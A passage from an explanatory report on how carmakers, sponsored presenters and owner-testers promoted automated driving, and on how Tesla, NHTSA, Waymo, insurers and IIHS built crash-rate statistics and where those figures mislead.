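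The forecasts could affect how people drive now, because an owner who hears that her car will need no driver next year may conclude that it hardly needs one today. They may also help explain why most people in the British survey who thought a self-driving car was already on sale named Tesla, though the survey can't separate the effect of the forecasts from that of the product name. Musk sometimes made such claims in the present tense. In August 2025, days after a jury found Tesla partly liable for a fatal Autopilot crash, he posted "Teslas can drive themselves!", as Techdirt's *Elon Says Teslas Drive Themselves* (2025) reports. The software in customers' cars still required supervision.

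### The Mercedes advertisement

Mercedes-Benz did this too. In March 2016 it began running an American television commercial, "The Future", for its new E-Class. The commercial opened with a driverless concept car whose occupants sat facing each other. An E-Class then overtook it, and the driver took his hands off the wheel while the car steered left. The narrator asked, "Is the world truly ready for a vehicle that can drive itself?" and then called the E-Class a concept car that was "already a reality". Small print on the screen read, "Vehicle cannot drive itself, but has automated driving features."

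Consumer Reports (2016) and other safety advocates described the E-Class commercial in a July 27 letter to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising. The commercial had aired nationally nearly 500 times. The letter cited FTC guidance that advertisers can't use fine print to contradict the rest of an advertisement or to clear up a false impression. Consumer Reports had also tested the car, and its *Hitting the Brakes on Confusing Car Claims* reports that the E-Class headed off the road on a gently curving off-ramp when testers deliberately misused the system.

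Mercedes denied that the commercial was misleading but took it "out of campaign rotation" within about a day of the letter, according to Reuters' *Mercedes pulls U.S. ad touting self-driving car* (2016). Tesla's video was still on the company's website in January 2023, when Reuters reported how Tesla had made it.

### What the manual and the screen said

Tesla's warnings to its drivers were frequent and blunt. NHTSA (2017) listed them when it closed its investigation of the Florida crash that killed Joshua Brown. The 2016 Model S manual told drivers to hold the steering wheel while using Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps the car in its lane, and not to use it on city streets or "depend on Autosteer to determine an appropriate driving path". It warned that ignoring these instructions could cause death. Tesla repeated the limits in an agreement that drivers had to accept before first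 using Autosteer, and the release notes for new software referred them to the manual. Each time a driver switched Autosteer on, the screen displayed a reminder to keep both hands on the wheel and be ready to take over.

The car also partly enforced the rule that drivers keep their hands on the wheel. If it detected no hands, it showed a visual alert, then sounded a chime after 15 seconds and a louder one 10 seconds later. If the driver didn't respond within another five seconds, the car slowed down. From September 2016, a driver who ignored the alerts lost Autopilot for the rest of the drive.

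NHTSA found no defect. It noted that some other authorities had objected to the name Autopilot, but treated the name as outside its investigation. Its review therefore covered Tesla's warnings to drivers but not the publicity that might have led drivers to disregard those warnings.

The man in the video "is not doing anything", but the on-screen box tells drivers to always keep their hands on the wheel. Musk praised the car's driving on "urban streets", where the manual forbade Autosteer. Tesla could answer that the film showed software in development and so did not literally contradict the instructions, but its caption did not tell viewers this. The car did not enforce the rule about city streets, since drivers could switch Autosteer on anywhere. An owner who tried it in town might well have found that it worked.

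### Why the warning may not undo the impression

A warning can teach people what to do without changing what they think the car can do. In Singer and Jenness's driving experiment, the closest research on this, nearly all the participants learned that they had to watch the road, but those whose materials emphasized the car's abilities still overestimated what it could do. Such drivers know the rule but see little reason for it, as many people do with a low speed limit on an empty road.

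Putting the warning right next to the claim helps somewhat. In the British survey, adding "(Supervised)" to "Full Self-Driving" made the worst misunderstanding rarer, but just as many people still answered wrongly. Viewers of the Mercedes commercial could also read the small print every time they heard the claim, but the narration and the pictures of a driver with hands off the wheel drew their attention away from it.

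Repetition may even work against a warning. A Tesla owner sees the warning box on the screen every time she turns on Autosteer, and on almost every drive nothing goes wrong. Parasuraman and Riley found that operators learn to ignore alarms that are often false. The box states a permanent duty, so it isn't a false alarm, but it could come to feel like one. Meanwhile, each new forecast or video gives her another reason to think the system is nearly finished. This part of the explanation is an inference, because neither the experiment nor the survey exposed people to the same claim over months, as advertising does.

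The caption in Tesla's video may have done particular damage here. It said the person in the driver's seat was there "for legal reasons", so viewers could dismiss every later warning as something lawyers had insisted on. The warnings were actually needed because the system on sale could not be trusted to drive alone.

### The company's case

Tesla's defenders can say that Musk believed his forecasts and often hedged them. Fortune (2024) quotes him as calling his Cybercab production figures "just my best guesses" and reports that he has admitted being optimistic about timelines. In July 2023 he said, "I've been wrong in the past, I may be wrong this time." Tesla has also written that full autonomy depends on regulatory approval and on the system proving far more reliable than human drivers. Driverless Teslas did eventually carry passengers, which suggests that the company was seriously trying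 to solve a hard problem and underestimated it.

On this view, the warnings were clear, and an owner who had dismissed several notices telling her to hold the wheel could not reasonably claim she hadn't been warned. Elluswamy testified that drivers could fool the system into registering their attention, but that he saw no safety issue with Autopilot if they were paying attention.

The argument about the warnings convincingly shows that Tesla told owners their duty, but not whether the publicity made them take it less seriously. The argument about sincerity is harder to accept in full. Musk did not always hedge. In February 2019 he said he was certain that cars would drive themselves without intervention that year, and added, "That is not a question mark." His main forecasts of unsupervised driving were also too optimistic for a decade, whereas a forecaster who was simply unlucky would sometimes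 have been too pessimistic. He may have believed each date when he gave it, but by 2019 he had good reason to distrust his own estimates.

Outsiders with less information could make more accurate forecasts than the company. In October 2024, Musk expected a robotaxi service in Texas and California the following year. Morningstar analyst Seth Goldstein told Fortune that Tesla might manage one "on a small scale" but doubted it would be extensive. The service that opened in Austin eight months later was small, and every car had a person on board to monitor it.

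## Sponsored videos, owner-influencers and public campaigns

Musk made his forecasts in his own name, so anyone who distrusted him could discount them. Companies have also reached the public through speakers whom the audience already trusts, such as a science presenter or an owner with a popular video channel. The company provides money, access to its technology, or both, and the speaker makes its claims more credible than they would be in an advertisement. Lee and See noted that people who have not used a machine often go by reputation, and viewers may trust a well-regarded presenter even on subjects he has only just taken up.

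The speaker can be sincere, since a company may choose people who already agree with it. Its support then gives them better material without changing their opinion. Access also influences a video in ways that are hard to see, because the company decides who rides in the car and can choose not to invite them again.

### Waymo and Veritasium

On July 23, 2021, the science channel Veritasium published *Why You Should Want Driverless Cars On Roads Now*, a video about Waymo's robotaxis in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona. Its presenter, Derek Muller, has a doctorate in physics education research. He disclosed in the video's description that Waymo had sponsored it and given access to its technology and staff. His list of references starts with Waymo's safety reports.

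Muller admitted on camera that it felt "weird getting into a car with no driver". Glasp's page of the same title (2021) summarises his argument, which starts from the claim that human error causes 94 percent of accidents. Automated cars don't get drunk or distracted, so they should prevent many of these accidents. Waymo's cars had covered over 20 million miles, more than any human driver, with very few accidents, most of which other drivers had caused. Waymo also launched only cars at Level 4 or above, so passengers didn't have to supervise. It hoped to make driverless cars commonplace within five years, starting in big cities.

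The evidence in 2021 was weaker than the title suggests. A safety driver was on board for most of the 20 million miles, and 20 million miles were too few to show whether the cars killed fewer people than human drivers do. Weeks earlier, The Next Web (2021) had described a Waymo that failed to cope with road works and blocked traffic while its passenger, JJ, talked to the company's support staff. JJ's scariest moment was a left turn in front of oncoming traffic.

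Later that year Tom Nicholas, who makes video essays, responded with *Veritasium: A Story of YouTube Propaganda*. He argued that Muller had uncritically presented a sponsor's case as education, and he disputed much of the evidence. Muller accused Nicholas of distortions and factual errors in a reply that a user copied into a forum thread by rebecca (2021), *Veritasium 被指传播 Misinformation*. Nicholas then answered the reply.

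Their most important disagreement was about safety. Muller cited a study that reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from Waymo's operating area and simulated how Waymo's software would have driven. In almost all of them, the software avoided the crash or made it less severe. Nicholas answered that Waymo employees had written the study, that he could find no sign of peer review, and that a few Phoenix suburbs do not represent other places. These were fair objections in 2021. Since then, Waymo has expanded to ten US metropolitan areas. In November 2026, Fortune reported on Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, which found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers had. That analysis is also Waymo's own, but it is based on crashes on real roads, so it supports Muller's conclusion about Waymo better than the study he cited.

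Nicholas was right to question the claim that human error causes 94 percent of crashes. He described a road with an overgrown hedge and worn markings, where investigators could blame the driver for a crash that the road helped to cause. The figure comes from an NHTSA survey, and the agency cautioned that a driver's last error before a crash is not necessarily its cause. A machine also would not necessarily prevent every crash that begins with human error, since it can make errors of its own.

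Muller replied that Waymo's cars carry maps and would know where a hidden stop sign is. Nicholas pointed out that the video had not mentioned these maps, and doubted that anyone could afford to map the whole United States. Cost has not confined Waymo to Phoenix, but the company still serves only ten metropolitan areas. The five-year forecast period ended in July 2026. By then Waymo was giving about 500,000 paid rides a week, but driverless cars were "commonplace" in a few cities at most. Batur and Pendyala's survey had found early that year that few US adults had ever ridden in one.

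The two also argued over the 2013 crash of an Asiana airliner in San Francisco, which Muller had used as an example of human failure. He quoted the NTSB's finding that the crew had mismanaged the descent. Nicholas quoted the next sentence, in which the board listed the complexity of the plane's automation, and poor documentation and training, as contributing factors. Both quotations were accurate, and together they support Waymo's decision not to rely on a human supervisor. The crew had lost track of what the automation was doing, and Level 2 drivers are prone to the same mistake.

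Muller wrote of his opinion on driverless cars, "No one has to pay me to tell you that." This is believable because, according to Glasp, he was already arguing in an earlier video featuring a BMW concept car that the main problem was the need to develop driverless cars faster. Waymo probably didn't change his mind, but it did pay him to present his view persuasively to a large audience. Nicholas's complaint about omissions is harder to dismiss. Muller did show his car being overcautious and having to circle the block, but viewers could have judged the service better if he had also told them about the maps and the road works.

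### Tesla's chosen testers

Tesla relied mainly on giving owners early access to its software. Many of those who received FSD Beta, the test version, from October 2020 posted videos of their drives on YouTube. Vice's *How Tesla's 'Self-Driving' Beta Testers Protect the Company From Critics* reports that Tesla picked the members of its early-access programme and that they seemed to be investors, fan-club presidents or other loyal customers. Most also posted referral links and received benefits such as free charging when someone used one.

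The testers had signed a non-disclosure agreement. Tesla barred them from speaking to the media, warned them that many people wanted the company to fail, and encouraged them to "consider sharing fewer videos". Unlike viewers of a sponsored Veritasium video, who could read who had paid for it, people watching the testers' videos had no comparable notice of the terms until Vice revealed them in September 2021.

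That month Galileo Russell, one of the testers, filmed his car driving under the Seattle monorail five times. On one run it swerved into a turn towards pedestrians on a crosswalk, and he had to brake and take the wheel. He posted the video as evidence of progress. Taylor Ogan, a hedge fund owner, shared a clip of the swerve on Twitter, where it spread widely. Russell then deleted his video, saying that Tesla didn't want testers to share everything and that he would be "more selective" about what he posted.

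Which drives testers choose to publish matters more than any single video. Rafael Santoni, another tester, said that he left at least 90 percent of his testing unpublished because publishing it would take too much work. A random selection of his drives would still fairly represent the system's performance, but if testers leave out the bad drives, viewers will overestimate the system even if every clip is accurate. Tesla released no performance data for FSD Beta that could have corrected that impression.

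Viewers can also read too much into a drive that goes well. Steve Casner, a NASA researcher who studies how people use automation, told Vice about a friend who had seen a Tesla make room for a motorcycle and drawn broad conclusions about what Teslas could do. Casner objected that the car doesn't learn a concept such as "motorcycles in traffic" the way a person does, so one success is weak evidence that it will handle the next situation. While Russell was praising one version of the software, Kim Paquette in Rhode Island was using the same version and posted a drive in which she had to intervene several times a minute.

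The secrecy drew NHTSA's attention because the agency uses consumers' reports to find defects. In a letter of October 12, 2021, NHTSA (2021) called any agreement that might dissuade testers from reporting safety concerns to it "unacceptable", and ordered Tesla to hand over its agreements or face penalties of up to $22,992 a day. The day before the letter, Musk had joked that the agreement would be available "in perforated rolls", and Jalopnik's *Tesla Does Away With The NDA On FSD Beta Footage* took this to confirm that Tesla had dropped it. Jalopnik argues that the terms had hardly mattered, since unflattering videos were easy to find and Tesla had left them online. This is partly right, but Russell's deletion shows that a tester could censor himself without any enforcement. Two testers Vice approached said they mainly wanted to avoid making Tesla look bad.

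In February 2022 Tesla fired John Bernal, an employee who ran a YouTube channel called AI Addict and had posted a video of an accident with FSD. According to Bloomberg's *Tesla Fired Worker Who Posted YouTube Video of FSD Accident*, he said one reason his manager gave was that the channel was a conflict of interest.

Tesla again chose its audience when it opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that the invited passengers tended to be Tesla enthusiasts and that first impressions were heavily positive. The passengers also filmed the cars' mistakes. One car drove on the wrong side of a double yellow line, and Rob Maurer, the money manager who posted the video, told viewers that "this wasn't a safety issue" because no other vehicles were in sight (CBS News, 2025). NHTSA contacted Tesla the day after the launch (Fortune, 2025). As with Russell's drive, critics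 and regulators were able to use a supporter's footage without accepting his interpretation.

### Education campaigns

Digital Trends describes a Waymo campaign of digital, outdoor and radio advertising with a website called "Let's Talk Self-driving", and publicity in which passengers check their phones, yawn and fall asleep. These images accurately show what a robotaxi passenger may do, but they would be dangerous in an advertisement for driver assistance. In January 2021 Waymo stopped calling its technology "self-driving" because some carmakers were using the term for systems that needed a driver.

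Waymo, General Motors and other companies formed the coalition Partners for Automated Vehicle Education (PAVE) in 2019 with non-profit groups such as the National Safety Council. In November 2020, PAVE invited Liza Dixon to explain her criticism of the industry's marketing in an online panel, *Autonowashing*. PAVE told its audience that a driver who must supervise a system needs to understand the system's shortcomings.

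That advice is sound, and it also suits companies that build driverless cars. If drivers mistake Level 2 systems for self-driving ones and crash, people may blame the whole technology, so Waymo has a commercial interest in the public learning the difference. An industry campaign is less likely to dwell on questions where its members and the public disagree, such as whether a city should be able to refuse robotaxis.

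### Opponents and competitors

Opponents of a technology also buy publicity. The Dawn Project, which the software executive Dan O'Dowd founded, campaigns against FSD and paid for a commercial during the February 2023 Super Bowl that showed a Tesla hitting child-sized dummies. O'Dowd also runs Green Hills Software, which sells software to carmakers, though this business interest doesn't make the footage false. An opponent who stages tests can select the failures, just as a supporter can select the successes, so a commercial like this can show that a failure is possible but not how often it happens.

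A messier dispute followed "Can You Fool a Self-Driving Car?", a March 2025 video by Mark Rober, a former NASA engineer and one of YouTube's most popular science presenters. Rober compared a Tesla Model Y on Autopilot, which relies on cameras, with a car that used lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Luminar, a lidar maker, had equipped the second car. Rober tested how each car reacted to a child-sized dummy, including in fog, spraying water and bright light. The final test was a wall painted to look like the road ahead, and the Tesla drove straight through it. The lidar car passed every test and Autopilot failed half of them, according to Overclock3D's *YouTuber defeats Tesla Autopilot in cartoonish fashion*.

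Rober's video reached 10 million views in two days. *Mark Rober's Tesla video was more than a little weird* objects that neither car was self-driving, despite the video's title. Electrek points out that Rober said in his first line that he was using Autopilot, not the more sophisticated FSD. Both points are correct. His results are evidence about Autopilot, but the title encouraged viewers to apply them to self-driving cars.

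Critics also claimed that Autopilot was off when the car hit the wall. Rober published the raw footage and wrote that he did not know why Autopilot "disengages 17 frames before hitting the wall" (quoted in Sportskeeda, 2025). At normal video speeds, 17 frames last between half and three-quarters of a second. If Autopilot was on until then, it had already failed to brake in time, so the late disengagement is a weak defense of the system.

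The YouTuber Kevin Paffrath went further and alleged that Luminar was paying Rober, according to Futurism. The raw footage cannot settle that, because it doesn't show who paid for the video. Luminar stood to gain, and EarlyGame reports that it showed the video on its website and later removed it. Fog, unlike a painted wall, is a hazard that drivers meet. NHTSA had opened an investigation in October 2024 after four reported crashes involving FSD, and Krisher notes in *US agency says Tesla's public statements imply that its vehicles can drive* that it concerned low visibility. Luminar's interest is a good reason to have someone else repeat the fog test, but it doesn't justify assuming that the result was wrong.

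### What viewers do with a label

The driving experiments that come closest to testing these videos are the German simulator study and Singer and Jenness's AutonoDrive test, in which a more flattering introduction changed what drivers did or expected. A persuasive video could plausibly do something similar. But the researchers wrote their own materials and did not show participants the videos by Muller, Rober or Tesla's testers, so they did not measure the effect of a familiar presenter. View counts don't measure how many viewers changed their minds.

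Lee Chen, a marketing professor at Suffolk University, and her colleagues found that clear disclosure increased engagement with sponsored videos. They had predicted that it would reduce engagement, as she explains in Today in Digital's *Cracking the Code on Sponsored Videos*. The finding suggests that companies have little to lose by being open about sponsorship. It doesn't show that disclosure makes a claim more convincing, because people can engage with a video that they don't believe.

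A sponsorship label also can't tell viewers whether a claim is true. The evidence on Waymo's safety is now closer to Muller's case than to the view of someone who rejected it in 2021 only because Waymo had paid for it. Fourmilab's *The Case for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), a blog post published two days after the video, was a better response. The blogger shared the video, named the sponsor, traced the safety argument to a report Waymo had published that February, and warned that this was "far from a unanimous opinion".

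Viewers could better judge such videos if the label also showed whether the company chose the route, whether it could veto the edit, and how many drives the presenter left out. Tesla's testers could have disclosed how many drives they left out, but their agreement encouraged them to share less.

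## Safety statistics: how a crash rate is built and how it can mislead

A crash rate is supposed to count the bad drives that hand-picked videos leave out. It is the number of crashes divided by the number of miles driven, and publishers usually compare it with the rate for another group of cars. Someone has to decide which crashes and miles to count and which cars to use for comparison. Any of these decisions can change the answer severalfold, and a reader who sees only "40 percent fewer" or "ten times safer" can't tell what they were.

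### The 40 percent claim

In January 2017, NHTSA closed its investigation of the crash that killed Joshua Brown. It found no defect and reported that the crash rate of Teslas "dropped by almost 40 percent" after the company installed Autosteer. NHTSA calculated this from mileage and airbag data that Tesla supplied for 43,781 cars from the 2014 to 2016 model years. All had the Autopilot package, but some had been on the road before Tesla sent them Autosteer as a software update, so the agency could compare crash rates before and after the update.

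The agency counted 86 airbag deployments over 64.8 million miles before Autosteer was installed, or 1.33 per million miles. Afterwards it counted 192 over 235.9 million miles, or 0.81 per million, which is 39 percent lower. According to a footnote, both rates covered all miles driven, whether or not the driver was using Autopilot. The agency was therefore comparing cars that had Autosteer with cars that did not have it yet.

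Musk tweeted the finding the same day, and Bloomberg ran a headline calling Autopilot vindicated. According to Claims Journal, Tesla was still citing the figure in 2018, after a Model X on Autopilot hit a highway barrier in California and its driver died. Niedermeyer (2019), in *NHTSA’s Flawed Autopilot Safety Study Unmasked*, argues that the finding ended any momentum towards regulating the system. That is hard to prove, but a safety regulator's word surely carried more weight than a carmaker's.

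NHTSA had not published the counts behind the percentage, so nobody outside the agency could check it. Randy Whitfield, who runs Quality Control Systems, a small data-analysis company in Maryland, asked for the counts in February 2017 and sued that June. NHTSA withheld them, arguing that their release would harm Tesla's competitive position. Safety Research & Strategies' *New Analysis Challenges Bold Tesla Claims* reports that the judge was not persuaded and observed that the agency seemed to have simply divided airbag deployments by miles. NHTSA released the data in November 2018, 641 days after Whitfield's request.

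### Miles that counted for neither side

Whitfield's reanalysis for Quality Control Systems, *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019), traces most of the reported improvement in crash rate to missing mileage. NHTSA had asked Tesla for each car's mileage when Autosteer was installed. Tesla instead supplied the last odometer reading before the installation and the next one after it. If a car had readings at 2,000 and 9,000 miles, NHTSA counted the first 2,000 miles as "before" and everything past 9,000 as "after", leaving out the 7,000 miles in between. For many cars, one or both readings were missing.

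| What the data contained | Cars | Deployments before | Miles counted before | Deployments after | Miles counted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact mileage at installation | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 million | 64 | 52.8 million |
| Two readings with a gap between them | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 million | 45 | 63.2 million |
| Only the reading after installation | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 million |
| Neither reading | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 million |

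The bottom two rows include 18 airbag deployments from before Autosteer but no miles from that period. Counting crashes without their miles raises the "before" rate, which makes a later rate look better by comparison.

The cars with a gap between readings have a milder version of the same problem. Their uncounted miles come to about 58 million, nearly as many as NHTSA counted as "before" for the whole fleet. If half of those miles were driven before Autosteer was installed and half after, the crash rate would have fallen by about 21 percent instead of 39 percent. If all of them were driven before installation, the rate would have risen by about 16 percent. The true split is unknown, but Quality Control Systems found the gap concentrated among cars with the fewest recorded "before" miles, which suggests that much of the missing driving happened before installation.

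Only the 5,714 cars in the top row, 13 percent of the total, had complete mileage. In those cars the rate rose 59 percent after Autosteer, from 0.76 to 1.21 deployments per million miles.

The data do not show that Autosteer caused those extra crashes. They cover only cars that survived long enough to receive the software, so they leave out crashes that destroyed a car before then but include those that destroyed one afterwards. This makes the earlier period look safer than it was. The records show signs of this, since 83 of the 86 cars with an airbag deployment before Autosteer went on to drive more miles after it arrived. The data also did not record whether anyone was using Autosteer when a car crashed.

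Whitfield doubted the data themselves. When he fitted a statistical model to the complete records, cars that had driven further appeared less likely to have had an airbag deployment, the opposite of what one would expect. He wrote that his company could not judge whether the data were trustworthy.

A sounder study would have included similar Teslas without Autopilot, as Whitfield suggested, but NHTSA had not asked for data on them. That comparison would also have helped account for automatic emergency braking, which some of the cars lacked for part of the "before" period. Niedermeyer points out that IIHS credited emergency braking and collision warnings with a 40 percent cut in frontal collisions, so even a real improvement might not have come from Autosteer.

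Tesla replied that the reanalysis covered only about 1 percent of the miles its cars had by then driven on Autopilot. That was a fair reason not to rely on the 59 percent figure, but it applied equally to the 40 percent figure Tesla had been quoting. NHTSA had already backed away from its comparison in May 2018, calling it "cursory" and saying it had not assessed whether Autosteer was effective. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith told Claims Journal that an overworked agency had made a back-of-the-envelope calculation that took on more significance than anyone intended. That seems the most likely explanation, though it doesn't excuse withholding the numbers for nearly two years.

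### Tesla's safety reports

In 2018 Tesla began publishing its own crash rates. For the last quarter of that year, it reported one crash for every 2.9 million miles on Autopilot and one for every 1.6 million miles in Teslas not using it.

Autopilot is meant for highways, where drivers crash less often per mile. Tesla later estimated that American drivers have one major collision per 1.5 million miles on highways, one per 505,000 miles elsewhere and one per 660,000 miles overall. If drivers used a system only on highways and it prevented no crashes, they would still go 1.5 million miles between major collisions, more than twice the average for all roads, and the system's maker could call it twice as safe.

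Tesla also counts a narrow class of crashes. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) explains that the company receives data mainly on crashes that fire an airbag, a seat-belt pretensioner or the device that lifts the hood to protect pedestrians. Airbags deploy in 18 percent of police-reported crashes. Even some severe crashes go uncounted, because the car needs a cellular signal and an undamaged antenna to report them.

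In July 2025 Tesla's finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, told investors that a car on FSD was ten times safer. Reuters (2026) found that Tesla had compared its airbag crashes with federal figures for crashes in which a vehicle was towed, many of which are too mild to trigger an airbag. Tesla could have used the count of airbag crashes in the same federal data. When Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician now at the University of Michigan, used that count for Reuters, the tenfold advantage fell to about threefold.

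Benedetti cautioned that this did not make FSD three times safer either. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average American vehicle 12.8, and newer cars of every make are more likely to have safety features such as automatic emergency braking. Tesla also counts a crash against FSD only if the system was on within the five seconds before it, whereas federal rules require companies to report crashes that happen up to 30 seconds after the system is switched off. If a driver takes over from FSD in trouble and crashes six seconds later, Tesla leaves the crash out of its FSD figures and counts it as a crash by a human driver.

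In November 2025, Tesla improved its method by removing Autopilot from the calculation and separating highways from other roads, and its headline claim fell from ten times to seven. But it kept comparing airbag crashes with tow-away crashes. Tesla explains in its fine print that it chose the tow-away data because another federal source consists mostly of crashes that caused only property damage. It also concedes that its estimate of the American average may be too high or too low.

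In the same fine print, Tesla calls the comparison with its own manually driven cars the most direct one. It is, because both groups use the same sensors and the same definition of a crash, but it also shows a much smaller advantage for FSD. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) reports 830 major collisions over 4.4 billion FSD miles, or one per 5.3 million miles. The table compares that figure with each of Tesla's baselines.

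| Comparison group | Miles per major collision | FSD's apparent advantage |
|---|---|---|
| All US vehicles | 660,000 | 8 times |
| Teslas driven manually, without active safety features | 855,000 | 6 times |
| Teslas driven manually, with active safety features | 2.2 million | 2.4 times |

In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Phil Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who specialises in automated vehicle safety, examines Tesla's November 2025 figures for its cars without active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking. Koopman says Tesla built these cars before 2014. Off the highway, they went 776,000 miles between major collisions, compared with 505,000 for the average American vehicle of about the same age. The cars also lacked FSD, so part of Tesla's advantage must come from its drivers, the places they live or the way the company counts.

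The remaining adjustment is for road type. On highways alone, Koopman calculated that FSD went 1.8 times as far between major collisions as manually driven Teslas with active safety features on. In 2026 Tesla published a more detailed breakdown in *Article 39*, a dashboard of evidence for exemptions from European vehicle rules. It shows that FSD had 44.7 percent fewer major collisions on highways than manually driven Teslas, again a factor of 1.8. For other roads, EVwire reports 68.8 percent fewer on arterial roads, 49.6 percent fewer on urban roads and 40.3 percent fewer on local streets.

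These are Tesla's strongest figures, and they may reflect a real benefit, but drivers choose when to use FSD. They tend to switch it off where it makes them nervous, and it can shut itself off in sun glare, leaving the hardest miles on each kind of road to the human driver. The five-second rule also tilts the comparison in FSD's favor. Koopman concludes that a fair comparison might or might not find FSD more dangerous than manual driving, and that Tesla's report can't settle the question. Even a perfect comparison would measure FSD together with an attentive driver, so it wouldn't show how the system would perform alone.

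Tesla's critics can also misread these numbers. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a blog post from late November, argues that the software is getting worse, on the evidence that FSD cars now go fewer miles between collisions. But the post also reports that the share of FSD miles driven off the highway rose from 36 to 42 percent within a year. That shift would worsen the overall rate even if the software performed as well as before on each type of road.

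Tesla has used its crash statistics for more than selling cars. At the November 2025 shareholder meeting, Musk used a chart to claim 85 percent fewer crashes and said Tesla "almost" felt comfortable letting people text and drive. Six months later, Tesla still had not allowed it. Citing a Reuters review, Stan (2026) reports in *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data* that the company also gave its figures to regulators in Sweden and the Netherlands.

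### What insurers found about driver assistance

Insurance claims are good evidence of whether driver assistance prevents crashes because they don't depend on a carmaker's sensors. In 2018 the Highway Loss Data Institute, a sister organisation of IIHS, studied claims for the Tesla Model S. According to a summary by Quality Control Systems, cars with Autopilot enabled had 13 percent fewer collision claims, but there was no statistically significant change in claims for injuries or for damage to other people's property.

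Collision insurance pays for damage to the policyholder's own car. If Autopilot were preventing many crashes with other vehicles, claims for damage to those vehicles should have fallen too. The study may have had too few claims to detect a small fall, but it offers little support for a large safety benefit. It also accounted only for whether owners had Autopilot, not how often they used it.

The evidence for simpler technology is much better. IIHS estimated in 2016 that automatic emergency braking would cut rear-end crashes by 40 percent, but its 2024 review found little sign of a similar benefit from systems that also steer. One likely reason is that emergency braking acts only when the driver has failed to, while lane centering takes over a task that drivers already do well.

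Koopman adds that Teslas have an unimpressive insurance record for injury and medical claims. Loss tables like the ones he cites reflect the effects of both the car and the people who buy it, so they can't isolate the effect of Autopilot or FSD. They are still hard to reconcile with Teslas being seven times safer than the average car.

### Waymo's figures

A crash rate is easier to build for Waymo than for Tesla in one respect, because no driver decides when to switch Waymo's system on. Every mile without a human driver counts toward the software's record, including the difficult ones. Over 271.3 million such miles up to June 2026, Waymo reports 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, 82 percent fewer crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle, and 95 percent fewer with a serious or fatal injury. Its cars had about 180 injury crashes, compared with about 1,020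 predicted from the human rate, and three crashes with a serious or fatal injury, compared with 58 predicted.

To get the crash rate for human drivers, Waymo starts with police records and mileage from the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles on the types of road its cars use, and leaves out freeways. It then gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because crashes are more common in dense parts of a city. It also raises the human injury figure to account for the 32 percent of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates people never report to the police.

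Without that last correction, the human rate would drop from 3.77 injury crashes per million miles to about 2.6, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82 percent to about 74 percent. But Waymo makes no such correction for airbag crashes, and the reduction there is also 82 percent, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the correction.

The choice of city matters more. Human drivers in the San Francisco benchmark have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, against 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's cars have a slightly higher rate in San Francisco than in Phoenix, 0.67 against 0.56, yet the company can report a 90 percent reduction in San Francisco and only 71 percent in Phoenix. If Waymo had compared its San Francisco cars with Phoenix drivers, the reduction would have been about 66 percent, which is still large.

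Waymo also counts vehicles in crashes, rather than crashes, for both its own fleet and the human drivers it is compared with. Police recorded about 1.9 crashes per million miles nationally in 2022, but because most crashes involve more than one vehicle, the rate of vehicles in crashes was 3.3 per million miles. Comparing a robotaxi fleet's vehicle rate with the lower number would make the fleet look about 1.7 times as dangerous, relative to human drivers, as it is.

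Outsiders can check most of this, since Waymo offers its mileage, crash list and human benchmarks for download and has published its methods in peer-reviewed journals. Waymo also worked with the reinsurer Swiss Re to compare insurance claims over 25 million miles. They found 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers. Against human drivers in the newest cars, the reductions were still 86 and 90 percent, so the difference is not just a result of comparing new robotaxis with old cars. Waymo's role as a partner means the study was not fully independent.

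The most independent check came from IIHS in July 2026. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes a study of 2021 to 2024 for which researchers built their own comparison from federal crash reports. At the time, self-driving companies had to report even a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot, while ordinary drivers usually report only injuries or substantial damage. To make the reports comparable, the researchers removed duplicates and incidents that weren't real crashes, then kept only the crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which were 22 percent of 736.

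IIHS found that over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers and 81 percent fewer injury crashes. The 68 percent averages very different results across cities, from 76 percent fewer in Phoenix to 35 percent fewer in San Francisco and 4 percent more in Austin, where the sample was small. The injury result almost matches Waymo's own, which is good evidence that the company did not exaggerate its reduction in injury crashes. IIHS relied on Waymo for the mileage. Other robotaxi companies do not voluntarily disclose theirs, so the researchers could not calculate their crash rates.

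Critics of Tesla's robotaxis made the mistake that IIHS avoided. Fortune (2026) reported 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles in Austin, or one per 57,000 miles, and compared this with Tesla's estimate that average drivers have one minor collision per 229,000 miles. The robotaxis seemed to crash about four times as often. But the crashes that a robotaxi operator must report may be milder than the collisions Tesla counts in its statistics. If only 22 percent of the 14 were serious enough for a police report, that leaves about three, or one per 260,000 miles. The true share may well be higher, because the federal reporting threshold rose in 2025, and the human monitors riding in the cars may have prevented other crashes. The robotaxis had driven too few miles to tell whether they were safer or more dangerous than human drivers.

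Better objections to Waymo's figures concern driving conditions. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. Waymo's comparison also leaves out freeways, because it has too few miles on them, and none of its current cities gets much snow. The human benchmark does not adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. Waymo accepts these limits. Its record is therefore strong evidence about safety on city streets in places like Phoenix, but weak evidence about a snowy highway in Minnesota.

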